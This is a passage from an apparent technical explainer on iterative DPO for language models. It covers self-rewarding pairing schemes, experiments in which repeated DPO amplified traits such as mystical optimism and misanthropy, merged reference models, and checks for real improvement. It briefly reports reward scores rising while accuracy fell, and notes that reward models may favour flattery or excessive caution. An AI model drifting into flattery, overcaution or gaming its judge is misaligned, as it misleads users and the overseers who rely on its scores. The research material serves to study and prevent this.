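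1. The current model and the original model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses per prompt.
4. If the future model's best response scores higher than the chosen one, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

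The table compares the final models for Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was trained with four DPO runs, because a full round of the new method takes two.

| Training | Length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.9 | 8.8 |
| Older rejected responses only, four rounds | 25.7 | 13.4 |
| Older rejected and future chosen responses, two rounds | 27.9 | 14.6 |

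Most of the gain came from the older rejected responses. The advantage on AlpacaEval was 12.5 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 3.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and almost nothing for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Using a separate judge model, AutoJ-13B, instead of the model's own judgements improved both ordinary self-rewarding and the new method, so weak contrast was not the only limit.

Keeping the chosen responses fixed while the current model supplies the rejected ones works less well over many rounds. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that DPO then behaves almost like ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so their quality limits how good the model can become. The gap between chosen and rejected responses also narrows as the rejected ones improve.

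Pairing new responses with old ones is also risky. The models that produced them differ in style and attitude as well as quality, and DPO reinforces every consistent difference between winners and losers.

### Amplified traits

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in which the newer model's response always wins. They gave Qwen3 4B a trait by training it with DPO on 100 pairs in which the winning response showed that trait. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote the winning responses and the original model wrote the losing ones, and no judge compared them. GPT-4o mini then rated the strength of the trait and the coherence of the answers from 1 to 100.

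When each cycle started from the previous cycle's model, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew stronger in most settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misaligned advice hardly increased. Taking the losing responses from a more recent model did not prevent the growth, because the newest model still showed slightly more of the trait than the one before it.

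When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. The exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, but the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

Restarting from the original model changes the reference model as well as the starting point, but the exact solution of the DPO loss does not explain why this helps. With winners from the latest model and losers from the original, the loss is smallest when each response's implicit reward equals log(latest probability/original probability), up to a constant. Suppose the latest model is twice as likely as the original to write an optimistic answer. With β = 0.1, the exact solution after a restart makes that answer 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as under the original model, relative to an answer that the original and latest models are equally likely to write. Continuing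 from the latest model gives 2^11, so both methods would amplify the optimism enormously.

The difference must therefore come from stopping early. Most cycles used 40 to 160 pairs, once each. In that time, a restarted model has to relearn the trait from scratch, while a continued model adds to what it has already learned. Restarting may protect less when cycles are long, which fits the exception with the larger dataset.

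The writing got worse as the traits grew stronger. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most DPO runs, but fell sharply in three runs that combined a low β with more data. In a representative run, the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth cycle, and the mystical model wrote strings of brief, repetitive reassurances. Counting characters per sentence can therefore reveal a change that doesn't show up in a judge's coherence score.

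*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof that repeated self-training strengthens a model's initial biases if the model learns from examples roughly as Bayesian statistics prescribes. Roe and colleagues' results limit how broadly this theory applies. In their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the previous model's output usually preserved or weakened a trait, and only 12 of 270 runs with synthetic documents amplified one. DPO differs because it rewards the contrast between the newer model and an older one, whereas fine-tuning only copies the newer one.

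A real reward model could consistently favour a trait such as flattery or excessive caution, even though it would not always prefer the newer response. Roe and colleagues advise developers to track traits that human raters tend to like and to limit how many DPO cycles build directly on one another. The experiments show how amplification can happen, but they used small datasets and 12 test questions per trait, so they don't show how fast it would happen in a commercial model.

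### Merging earlier models into the reference

Restarting from the original model discards what later rounds learned. TPMM-DPO, Fu and Xue's method, instead changes the reference model. After each round, it averages the parameters of all the models so far, including the original:

merged parameters = w₀ · θ₀ + w₁ · θ₁ + … + w_t · θ_t,

where θ₀ is the original model's parameters, θ₁ those of the model after round one, and so on. The weights w are positive and sum to 1. The merged model becomes the reference for the next round.

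The method freezes the models and adjusts only the merging weights w until the merged model gives winning responses a higher probability than losing ones. On its own, this tends to put nearly all the weight on a single model, so the method adds an entropy term, with strength λ, that favours spreading the weight more evenly.

Merging slows the model's drift. Suppose each exact round adds 30 to the log-ratio gap between answers A and C from the egg-boiling example. With an ordinary reset, the gap is 30, 60 and 90 after three rounds. Now suppose the models are merged with equal weights, and that averaging parameters also averages log-probabilities, which is only approximately true of real networks. The reference for round two then has a gap of 15, the average of 0 and 30, so that round ends at 45. The next reference has a gap of 25, the average of 0, 30 and 45, so round three ends at 55. The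 gap keeps growing, but by less each round.

The table gives results after three rounds with 10% of the labels reversed. The first two columns show win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, and the last column shows win rates against GPT-4.1 Nano's responses.

| Reference model | Win rate, training domain (%) | Win rate, UltraFeedback (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round's model | 59.7 | 51.1 | 23.4 |
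| Simple average | 63.7 | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| Learned weights | 68.4 | 58.7 | 38.8 |

With learned weights, the model improved in round three, while ordinary iterative DPO got worse. The advantage was 6.9 points even when no labels were reversed, so merging did more than protect against noise. The advantage fell to 1.1 points when half the labels were wrong, because the labels then contained no preference for any choice of reference to recover.

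Part of the learned weights' lead comes from tuning. The win rate was 63.0% without the entropy term, 68.4% at λ = 0.1 and 64.8% at λ = 0.5, and Fu and Xue chose λ using the same win rates they report. Robust DPO, which needs no merging, reached 65.9%. Merging also requires storing every earlier model. The experiment covered only one model, which had 3 billion parameters.

### Checking for real improvement

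A rising score from the training judge is weak evidence of progress, because the score can rise despite any of the causes of failure described above. The evaluation needs at least one judge that was not used in training. For example, Fu and Xue call UltraRM's score the "gold" reward, but they also used UltraRM to choose the winning responses for training, so GPT-4.1 Nano's comparisons are better evidence for their method.

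A separate judge may still share the training judge's bias toward long or confident answers, a problem that tests with known answers avoid. Between rounds one and two of Liu and colleagues' run with the length penalty, the reward model's average score for the model's responses rose from −5.28 to −4.31, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% to 66.4%. Scores on other chat benchmarks also did not follow the same trend as AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, a single round of DPO scored 22.1%, higher than three rounds with the penalty (20.7%) or without it (18.1%).

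Average scores can also hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training the most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of scores from the small and large reward models. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, even though the gap between their averages narrowed over the rounds. Developers should measure KL divergence from the original model, not the previous round's model.

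Evaluations should compare each round's model with the same fixed model, on prompts that weren't used to decide when to stop. Response length, sentence length and the share of repeated phrases are easy to record alongside the win rate. Comparing the final model with one trained for a single longer round on the same prompts shows whether using multiple rounds helped.

Before starting another round, a developer can have people label a few hundred pairs of the latest model's responses and count how often the reward model picks the same winner. If agreement has fallen close to 50%, the reward model can no longer rank these responses reliably, and another round would train mostly on its errors.
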